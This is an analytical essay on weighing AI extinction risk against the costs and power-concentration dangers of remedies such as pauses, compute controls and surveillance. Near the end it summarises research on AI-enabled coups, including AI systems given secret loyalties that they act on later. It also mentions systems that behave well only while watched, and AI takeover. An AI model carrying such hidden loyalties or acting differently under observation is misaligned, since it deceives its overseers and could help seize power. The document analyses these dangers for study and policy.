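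Motivated reasoning is believing something because you want it to be true, and solution aversion is one kind. The biggest negative result comes from *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024), which tested 4,000 American adults for another kind, based on self-interest, and found no evidence of it. The journal accepted the study's plan before the researchers had any data, so they couldn't choose an analysis afterwards to get the result they wanted.

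Some participants could keep $20 from a donation to fight climate change. Others could only choose which of two climate charities received the $20. Both groups then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming, and could earn money for accuracy. If people deny climate change to excuse their own behaviour, the group that could keep the $20 should have guessed higher. About 41% of that group kept it, but the group's average guess was 33, compared with 36 in the other group. This small difference was in the opposite direction and well within chance. Being able to keep the money also didn't make people more likely to pick a video that played down climate change.

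The experiment was precise enough to rule out an increase of even one point in the average guess. It's strong evidence that a small, one-off temptation doesn't distort this belief. The result is still compatible with solution aversion, because $20 is trivial compared with a permanent tax or a change in who runs the economy, and because the experimenters never varied the remedy. They also paid for correct answers, which gives people a reason to set wishful thinking aside, whereas in politics hardly anyone loses money by being wrong about the climate.

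*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a much broader study, also gives little sign that conservatives are especially resistant to climate messages. It covers 11 messages and exercises tried on 51,224 people in 60 countries. Conservatives began with weaker belief in climate change, but there was no significant evidence that the interventions affected their beliefs differently from those of liberals. This is only indirect evidence about solution aversion.

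### When people like the remedy

Someone who already wants a world government or a smaller tech industry has a reason to welcome evidence that AI is dangerous. Kafka and colleagues use the term "solution attraction" for exaggerating a problem because the proposed remedy fits one's politics. Their experiments found both solution attraction and solution aversion, so when political parties disagree about how serious a danger is, one side may be playing it down, the other may be playing it up, or both.

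People who profit from a remedy have a financial reason to exaggerate the danger. An AI company that warns about its own models is also advertising how powerful they are, and it may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Safety researchers and campaigners raise money by citing the danger. Companies that want no rules have a reason to play it down, and they usually have bigger budgets. Disclosing who pays whom can reveal these interests, but it doesn't help identify exaggeration by sincere believers with no money at stake.

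A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but not to reject it. Imperial Chemical Industries saw that it could profit from selling substitutes for CFCs, but the ozone layer really was in danger.

According to Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About*, Kafka and Campbell advise people who want a problem taken seriously to offer several remedies, because an audience that hears of only one can easily reject the whole issue along with it. On this view, a campaigner who presents a global ban as the only answer to AI risk may make some listeners doubt the risk itself. But it would be manipulative for the campaigner to hide a costly remedy they think necessary.

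### Does this explain disagreement about AI?

Sceptics' objections give some support to Nielsen's view that experts disagree about AI mainly because they start from different assumptions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reviewed 42 interviews with AI experts and turned their most common objections into survey statements. These include the claims that human-level AI is too far away to worry about and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Both claims are about the danger itself rather than the drawbacks of preventing it.

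But interviews are a poor way to detect solution aversion, because people who have it don't know that their dislike of the remedy has influenced them. They would sincerely give the same technical objections as someone who had weighed the evidence impartially. So Nielsen could be right that nearly everyone is sincere, and many of them could still be biased.

Timing is better evidence for Nielsen's view. Arrhenius and Ångström disagreed about whether humans could warm the planet long before anyone proposed a carbon tax, so dislike of the tax can't have been the cause. Researchers likewise argued about superintelligence for years before any government considered limiting AI chips. Solution aversion probably didn't start that argument, but it could make it harder to settle now that the remedies are concrete and some would cost particular people a great deal. Nielsen's emphasis on professional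 training also doesn't explain why Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who have similar training, still disagree strongly.

An experiment could help settle how much disliking a remedy makes people doubt the danger, and existing surveys already include many of the elements it would need. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people at a public lecture at Harvard, who estimated the risk before and after the event. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, so estimates can change within an evening. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers didn't test different remedies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes questions that measure dislike of a remedy, such as whether people would support a global ban on data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans.

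The missing step is to vary the remedy at random. Everyone would read the same account of the danger, and one group would read nothing more. The other groups would each read about one of these remedies:

- outside audits, which are cheap and give nobody much power;
- a rule that every AI company must spend a large share of its budget on safety, which is expensive but leaves control where it is;
- a single agency that can switch off any large data centre, which might cost little but concentrates power;
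- a state takeover of all advanced AI research, which is expensive and also concentrates power.

Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI kills all humans by 2100 if nobody adopts any new measure. Without that condition, people might give a lower figure because they expect the remedy to work. The same panel of scientists should propose every remedy, so that party loyalty doesn't affect the answers. The researchers should ask about people's politics some weeks earlier, and would ask separately whether they support the remedy.

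If people are only unwilling to accept a remedy's burdens, support will differ between the groups but estimates of the danger won't. If solution aversion occurs, people who dislike a remedy will give lower estimates than similar people who read about no remedy, and comparing the groups will show whether money or power puts them off more. Solution attraction would raise the estimates. Reliably detecting a five-point shift would take about 600 people in each group, or 3,000 in all, if answers varied as widely as in Stoetzer and Zimmermann's experiment. It would take more people if only one side of politics reacts.

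## How much is it worth giving up to lower the risk of extinction from AI?

When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they usually value each death it prevents at about $10 million. This figure is called the value of a statistical life, and it is not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

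The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. Cutting everyone's chance of death by one percentage point is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. American output is about $85,000 a person a year, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove a 1% risk. That is about 12% of output a year if spread over 10 years, or 6% if spread over 20.

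This calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on caring about distant generations. But it gives the value of actually removing the risk, so a plan that costs $100,000 a person and has only an even chance of working isn't worth the money.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones built a model to work out the best amount to spend. In the model, AI either kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period or never does. People can lower the risk by giving up part of their income during those ten years, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before:

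risk = R × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ)

where

- R is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%;
- φ is the share of the risk that money could ever remove;
- ξ is the fraction of that removable share that one full year's output would eliminate;
- n is the total spending, measured in years of output.

Nobody knows φ or ξ, and Jones assumes both are one half. People should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. Jones calculates that they should spend 15.8% of output a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

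The answer depends heavily on how well the spending works, and not always in the obvious direction:

| Removable risk that a year's output would eliminate | Best spending, share of output per year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 15.8% |
| 80% | 12.5% |

People should spend less if money does little to lower the risk, or if it works so well that a small amount removes most of the risk. The best amount in the model is zero if the risk is a tenth of the original figure, or if spending is a fifth as effective. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for each unknown, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

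These percentages look too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft appears to count a decade of spending as a single year's. With the full cost included, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above roughly 2.4%, and the best amount reaches 15.8% of output when the risk is 10%.

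Jones's conclusion still holds for someone who thinks the risk is that high. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, the corrected model implies that it is worth giving up about 8% of output a year.

The model may also underestimate what small budgets can achieve. In its formula, the first billion dollars has only slightly more effect than the second, but a few early research results might matter a great deal. Spending 0.1% of output for ten years would cost $850 a person. It would break even if it lowered the risk from 1% to about 0.99%, which is a much easier test for a safety research programme to pass.

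### What waiting costs

Slowing AI down might take little public money, but it would delay any benefits. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) summarised an earlier model of how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. With one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, they should accept a 33% risk. If extra income matters less than this to people who are already well off, the figure falls to 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, they should accept about 25%, because longer life is worth far more to them than extra consumption.

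In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for another analysis.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good. Launching superintelligence at once then raises life expectancy as long as

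(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The launch is worthwhile for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit is 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

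| Risk removed per year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long delay to AI makes sense only when the risk of extinction is high and safety work lowers it at a moderate pace. If safety work is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls. A short delay is enough if the work is very fast.

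Bostrom's equation also gives the level of risk at which people should stop waiting:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk. Bostrom uses 2.5% for m₀ and about 0.07% for m₁. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, people should launch once the chance of extinction falls to about 19%. In this model, waiting another year at that point would lose more expected years of life than it saved, though few people would call a 19% risk safe.

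Bostrom also finds that people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less to them. People who expect life after superintelligence to be much better should usually wait less. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch. He thinks a pause would do the most good once the system exists and researchers can study it directly, and that it should often last only months or a few years. A badly designed pause could backfire by moving development to less careful countries, or by letting computing power pile up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

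Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but gives his own views, accepts that delay does harm but argues that Bostrom overestimates it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a rate of 0.75%. Carlsmith puts the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's prospects at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century. Even if safe superintelligence would end both these deaths and that risk, he estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

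For example, suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 20% today and would be 19% after another year of safety work. Waiting would prevent 80 million deaths on average, since that is 1% of 8 billion. About 60 million people would die during that year, and a launch today would have an 80% chance of going well and saving them, which is 48 million lives on average. Waiting prevents more deaths than that, so the delay is worthwhile. If the risk fell by only half a point, waiting would prevent only 40 million deaths, so launching today would be better for people alive now. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should still wait, because the half-point reduction is larger than the 0.1% chance of another catastrophe during the delay.

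Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is one divided by the 40 years that an average person has left. That is about three times too high for the next few years, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day supports Carlsmith's 0.75%. With a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year, using 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter than that, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

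Carlsmith also thinks a wise society would give future people a lot of weight. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people alive today want their children to be happy and the world to continue, as well as wanting long lives for themselves. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, but that it is still worth working out what it implies. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, though this doesn't show that they should. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

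Carlsmith's figures also suggest that a long pause may not always be worthwhile. If the risk from AI is only 1% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of delay lowers the risk by just 0.1 percentage points, and each later year lowers it by less. Demanding something like a formal proof of safety before anyone goes ahead could then do more harm than good. Carlsmith still expects that an ideally coordinated world would hold back for at least several years, but that ideal leaves out the cost of controlling chips and the chance that someone abuses the powers needed to enforce a delay.

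### Does a dangerous world make each rescue worth less?

In Carlsmith's calculation, dangers other than AI are a reason to hurry. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these other dangers also make reducing any single danger less valuable. Someone who survives AI may soon be killed by a pandemic or a war, so the future they gain may be short.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

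v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries, while at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the usual risk is 2% a century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. So people who think the usual risk is high should value each percentage point of reduction less, though most of them assume the opposite.

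The assumed total risk of extinction can greatly change the estimated cost of saving a year of life. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) re-examined a proposal to spend $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes. On one estimate of the biological danger, the programme would cost between $30 and $1,500 per year of life saved if the total risk of extinction were 1% a century, and between $12,500 and $625,000 if it were 20%. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

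All this assumes that the risk stays high century after century. Thorstad shows that if the risk eventually falls, the value of reducing it now depends heavily on how soon it falls. Suppose a measure cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%, and the risk later drops to 0.01% a century. The measure is worth 160 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts 50.

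Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, economic growth or settling other planets would make the world safe so soon. But he sets aside the possibility that matters most for superintelligence, that AI itself would make the world safe, because the question is too complicated for one paper. Bostrom and Carlsmith both think a safe superintelligence could greatly reduce other dangers. If they are right, AI brings a single period of danger, and getting through it is worth a great deal.

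*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never fall to almost nothing. Someone who gives the two-century scenario just a 10% chance should value the measure at 16 centuries or more. *Extinction risk and longtermism* likewise quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will or won't survive for a billion years. The reply is persuasive because 10% is not a tiny probability, but most of the value it assigns to the measure comes from a guess about the distant future.

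Thorstad's argument hardly affects the $100,000 calculation. If people have 40 years left, an extra 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year shortens their lives by less than a year on average. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify the cost of some efforts. His argument counts against claims that reducing extinction risk is vastly more important than everything else, but it gives much less reason to reject a measure that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

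### When a rival keeps going

A delay may fail to lower the risk if someone else goes ahead. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. One country's leaders believe the chance of extinction is 50% if they build it first, 60% if their rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

Stopping alone therefore raises the risk from 50% to 60%, and leaves the rival in control of the future if humanity survives. If both countries stop, the risk falls to 10%. The country gives up the same medicines and economic growth either way, but stopping fails the decision rule if the country does it alone and may pass if the rival stops too.

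People often describe this kind of race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may instead be a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter should stay for the stag only if the other does.

Adding some invented values to Carlsmith's probabilities shows how this works. Suppose each country values a world it leads at 100, a shared world at 75, a world its rival leads at 50 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country can then expect the following:

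| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
| Rush | 50 | 35 |

A country does better by going slowly if its rival does too, because 90% of 75 is more than 50% of 100, but it does better by rushing if its rival rushes. So whether both are rushing or both are going slowly, neither gains by changing course alone.

The result depends on how badly each country wants to lead. If a country values a shared world at less than about 56, it is better off racing even if its rival goes slowly. At a value of 45, both countries would prefer going slowly together to racing each other, but each would be tempted to race anyway, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They would also be tempted to race if going slowly did little to make AI safer.

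Carlsmith argues that assuming the worst can bring it about, since a country that expects its rival to cheat has good reason to cheat first. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma need some way to punish cheating, but in a stag hunt it may be enough for each to be confident that the other is holding back. Carlsmith doesn't claim that real governments are in a stag hunt. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever others do, and won't want an agreement.

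A country or company that is ahead can also slow down without being overtaken, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom judged in 2026 that the leading developers were a few months apart. A few months is enough for a short round of testing but far too little for the longer waits in his table.

### Can such uncertain numbers guide policy?

All these calculations use probabilities that nobody can check, which is why *Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects to halting progress. The objection is serious, because a government could justify almost any policy by choosing suitable numbers. When Bostrom assumes that people discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay ranges from nothing to 825 years, depending on how great the risk is and how quickly it falls.

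Averaging over many guesses about the risk still requires someone to choose the range, and that choice affects the result. Jones's simulations treat every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely. When he raises the top of the range to 10%, the average optimal spending rises from 8.1% of output to 20.7%.

Choosing a policy often doesn't require a precise probability of extinction. Carrying on as before is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough or the remedy is poor enough. It is more useful to ask how much a measure would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile, and whether people with very different views could agree that it would achieve this. The $850 research programme would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both believe it would achieve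 that. They would probably still disagree about a ten-year halt.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find that even if the risk is about 1%, near the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. This estimate is for removing the risk completely, in a model where successful AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year. It does not show that anyone knows how to remove the risk.

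Uncertainty is also a reason to prefer decisions that people can revise. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the first superintelligent system is. The chance that it kills everyone could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, which averages 50%. Researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and a system with a 20% chance of causing extinction fails a given test 20% of the time. Before counting any improvement in safety, a single pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan in this model is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, rather than fix a date in advance.

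Real tests may be much less informative, since a dangerous system might behave well while researchers are watching. They are also useless if competition or politics has already settled the launch date. Carlsmith therefore wants societies to build the means of stopping before they know whether they will need to. Building them requires less sacrifice than a long delay, and has some value for anyone who thinks the evidence might change their mind.

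## Can a remedy that concentrates power be as dangerous as the risk?

Estimates of how much safety is worth usually leave out the decision rule's Δq × M term, which represents the danger that somebody abuses the powers a measure creates. This term could be very large for a worldwide limit on AI, because whoever enforces the limit might use it to take power and never give it up. That would be lock-in, a regime or distribution of power that is practically impossible to undo. A remedy that makes lock-in much more likely could be as dangerous as the extinction risk it reduces. But an unrestricted race to build AI might also end in lock-in, and in that case the remedy adds less danger than it seems to.

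### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the best-known argument for accepting more concentrated power in exchange for safety. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

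His main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that found this out in the 1930s could have banned nuclear physics, but it couldn't have explained why, and some of the banned physicists would have worked out the secret. It couldn't have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

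Our survival so far is only weak evidence that no black ball exists. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a fire could spread across the planet once they learned enough chemistry to start one.

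Under the hypothesis, technological progress eventually makes devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

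- Police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it's false.

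### Why Bostrom considers surveillance and global governance

Bostrom first considers milder remedies. Ending all technological development would be so costly that he counts it as an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much if nuclear weapons were easy to make. He guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would lower the risk from them by only 5% or 10%, since the remaining half would usually be enough to cause a catastrophe.

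This leaves better policing and better global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, deliberately given the Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious, and the officers can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would mean an institution that could force any country to give up a dangerous technology and accept inspections. Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower could also do this, though it would not necessarily be legitimate.

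AI could create a need for either remedy, but in different circumstances. Only a few companies and governments can take part in a race to build superintelligence, so an agreement among them could in principle stop the race without anyone watching the general public. Mass surveillance becomes relevant if ordinary people can run an AI capable of helping them kill millions.

Narrow controls might have to become broader over time, because AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with 1% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow this progress, but stopping it completely is hard because research on algorithms doesn't need a huge, visible factory. Carlsmith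 thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research would be much scarier than controls on chips.

Bostrom doubts that societies can wait for a clear threat before they build a surveillance network. The network takes years to set up, but a blogger could publish instructions for a new weapon in an afternoon. One option is to build it early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could simply switch it on. He mentions designs that would need the consent of several independent parties to operate, and he suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He claims only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to favour stronger policing and governance, not that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

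He also predicts that after easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such a clear demonstration, the public might never be willing to act.

The Cold War supports the second half of this prediction. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, but they kept most of their nuclear weapons, even though Bostrom estimates that getting rid of them could have saved more than $10 trillion. A better explanation than cost is that neither side trusted anyone to enforce a ban, although both also believed that the weapons protected them.

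### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable and pointed to the downsides of relying too much on governance. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, had already described the worst of those downsides in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

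Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the worst of them didn't last long. Caplan asks whether their short duration was inevitable or lucky. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal because Stalin and Mao died and later leaders were unwilling to rule the same way. Economic failure doesn't explain the change, since both regimes were very secure while millions starved.

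Caplan thinks later leaders lost faith in the system largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could try to keep its officials ignorant by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea did, but then it would fall behind its rivals and become easier to conquer.

A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it, and its officials would have no better society to compare it with. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government will appear within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that a totalitarian world order is probably more likely than most people think.

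These figures are guesses, as Caplan says himself. The historical evidence is also thin, because the Soviet bloc collapsed in a connected series of events that he counts as basically one observation. His explanation of why competition between countries matters is more convincing than his numbers. It is a strong argument against a world government, but a much weaker one against a treaty that leaves the United States, China and other countries independent. Still, Caplan warns that a world with only a few countries, all totalitarian, could also be stable.

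Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, but that if it later became a tyranny, no free countries would be left outside it.

Caplan was especially worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday would be used as an excuse for world government. He accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. But he thought people have historically underrated moderation and inaction, because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time.

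He also argued that totalitarian governments are bad at noticing disasters, since reporting bad news can look like disloyalty. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. If an authority set up to prevent an AI catastrophe became tyrannical, its inspectors might be afraid to report that a system was dangerous, and the authority would then do less to prevent extinction.

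### The argument against draconian AI controls

The blogger thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, applies similar worries to AI. The target is the claim that slowing AI down would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe and cost only a short delay in its benefits. The argument has five steps:

1. Some proposals for slowing AI require strict control of the world's compute, the computing power that people use to train and run AI models.
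2. Whoever runs these controls will have great power, because the controls must be severe and because compute is so important.
3. They could use this power to make an authoritarian society permanent, and this is more likely at a time when many democracies are weakening.
4. A permanent authoritarian society could be worse than extinction, because it could include vast suffering and very little liberty.
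5. The controls may therefore create more risk than they remove.

Thedavidsj thinks strict controls would probably create significantly more risk. But the first four steps of the argument show only that strict controls carry a serious risk. Comparing that risk with the danger from AI requires probabilities, which thedavidsj doesn't give.

Much of the argument depends on how intrusive the controls must be. People who think mild controls could be enough often point to uranium, which governments have controlled for decades without creating a dictatorship. Thedavidsj replies that large amounts of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations and ignore the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so inspectors would have to look at what people do with them.

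Thedavidsj, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, spent months looking for a technical way to block only the most dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. This conclusion is informed, but a failed search doesn't prove that no method exists. Thedavidsj objects only to severe controls, and accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

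Carlsmith's most prominent worry about restraining AI is that it could concentrate power, but he gives a reason to doubt the second step when the controls apply within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration decides whether aircraft are safe without building or owning them. Likewise, a national AI regulator wouldn't need powerful AI of its own to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

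Separating the people who decide which AI systems are safe from those who control the most powerful ones is harder between countries than within one. An inspector checking an American system might see secrets that would help China, and one checking a Chinese system might see secrets that would help the United States, so neither government may trust an outside body to inspect its systems. The two countries might instead share everything in a single project, or the stronger one might impose its own rules. In both cases, the same people could hold both roles. Plan A includes ways of spreading this power among several parties.

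The third step also needs an explanation of how control over chips becomes permanent rule. An international office that licenses data centres has no army, so the danger is greater when the controls are run by a national government, which already has police and soldiers. That government could keep advanced AI for itself and its allies while denying it to opposition parties, newspapers and rival companies. If the economy ran largely on AI, the opposition might never recover.

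### Comparing extinction with lock-in

An invented example shows which numbers matter. Suppose that strict controls would change the chances of extinction and lock-in as follows:

| | Extinction | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 10% | 3% |
| With controls | 4% | 8% |

Let w be how bad lock-in is compared with extinction, so that w = 1 means they are equally bad. Leaving aside the containment cost, the controls are better if

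4 + 8w < 10 + 3w

which means that w must be less than 1.2. This is the decision rule again: the controls remove six percentage points of extinction risk and add five points of lock-in risk. They are just worth having even if lock-in is exactly as bad as extinction. If the containment cost were as bad as one percentage point of extinction risk, w would have to be less than 1.

Small changes in the probabilities make a large difference. Each row below changes one number and keeps the rest the same.

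| Change to the example | Controls are better if w is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Controls raise lock-in to 12%, not 8% | 0.67 |
| Controls lower extinction only to 7%, not 4% | 0.6 |
| The chance of lock-in without controls is 6%, not 3% | 3 |

Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few percentage points, so two reasonable people could easily reach opposite conclusions.

People may also disagree about w, the loss from a locked-in future divided by the loss from extinction. Suppose a thriving future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A locked-in future in which most people live fairly well but can never change their government might be worth 40. The loss would then be 60 instead of 100, so w would be 0.6. For w to be more than 1, the locked-in future would have to be worth less than 0, meaning it would be worse than nobody existing at all.

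Some tyrannies might be that bad. Caplan wrote that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction, but he also noted that many ordinary authoritarian governments give their citizens reasonable levels of prosperity and happiness. Most kinds of lock-in might therefore have a w below 1, but a small chance of something hellish can raise the average a lot. If there is a 90% chance that w is 0.6 and a 10% chance that it is 6, the average is 1.14, just below the limit of 1.2.

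### How an unrestricted race could concentrate power

Supporters of controls can reply that the chance of lock-in without controls is much higher than 3%. Thedavidsj asks readers to weigh controls against the alternatives, but doesn't discuss whether unrestricted AI development could create a permanent dictatorship.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, explains how a remedy that concentrates power might be as dangerous as the risk. Even dictators need soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within days, partly because troops refused to attack the crowd defending the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, people plotting a coup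 would need far fewer others to cooperate.

The Forethought researchers describe three ways advanced AI would make coups easier. The head of a state or company could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone who helps build an AI could give it a loyalty that others can't detect, which it could act on once the army or government relied on it. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The researchers think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

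Caplan argued that the real threat to totalitarian regimes came from secret doubters among their own senior officials. He therefore worried less about better surveillance than about technologies that could expose these doubters or keep an ageing dictator alive. AI officials that never came to doubt the regime would similarly remove one of the main protections against such regimes in Caplan's account.

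A race makes these dangers worse by rewarding speed and secrecy. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes a fictional scenario set in 2029, in which an American company builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The AI's successors improve very quickly, but competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government, fearing that China will overtake it, merges all American AI development into a single project. In this story, competition concentrates control of AI even though nobody set out to restrict it for the sake of safety.

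Power could also concentrate without a coup or a government takeover. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Forethought's Rose Hadshar argued that more gradual changes could leave a small elite in control of the world's main political and economic decisions. For example, governments might listen less to ordinary people if AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* covers forms of power other than political office, including military power, economic power, and control over facts and knowledge.

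One Forethought researcher considers AI-enabled coups about as important as the risk of AI itself taking over, and thinks that whoever seized one leading country could go on to dominate the world. No such coup has happened, so this judgement rests on plausible mechanisms rather than past cases.

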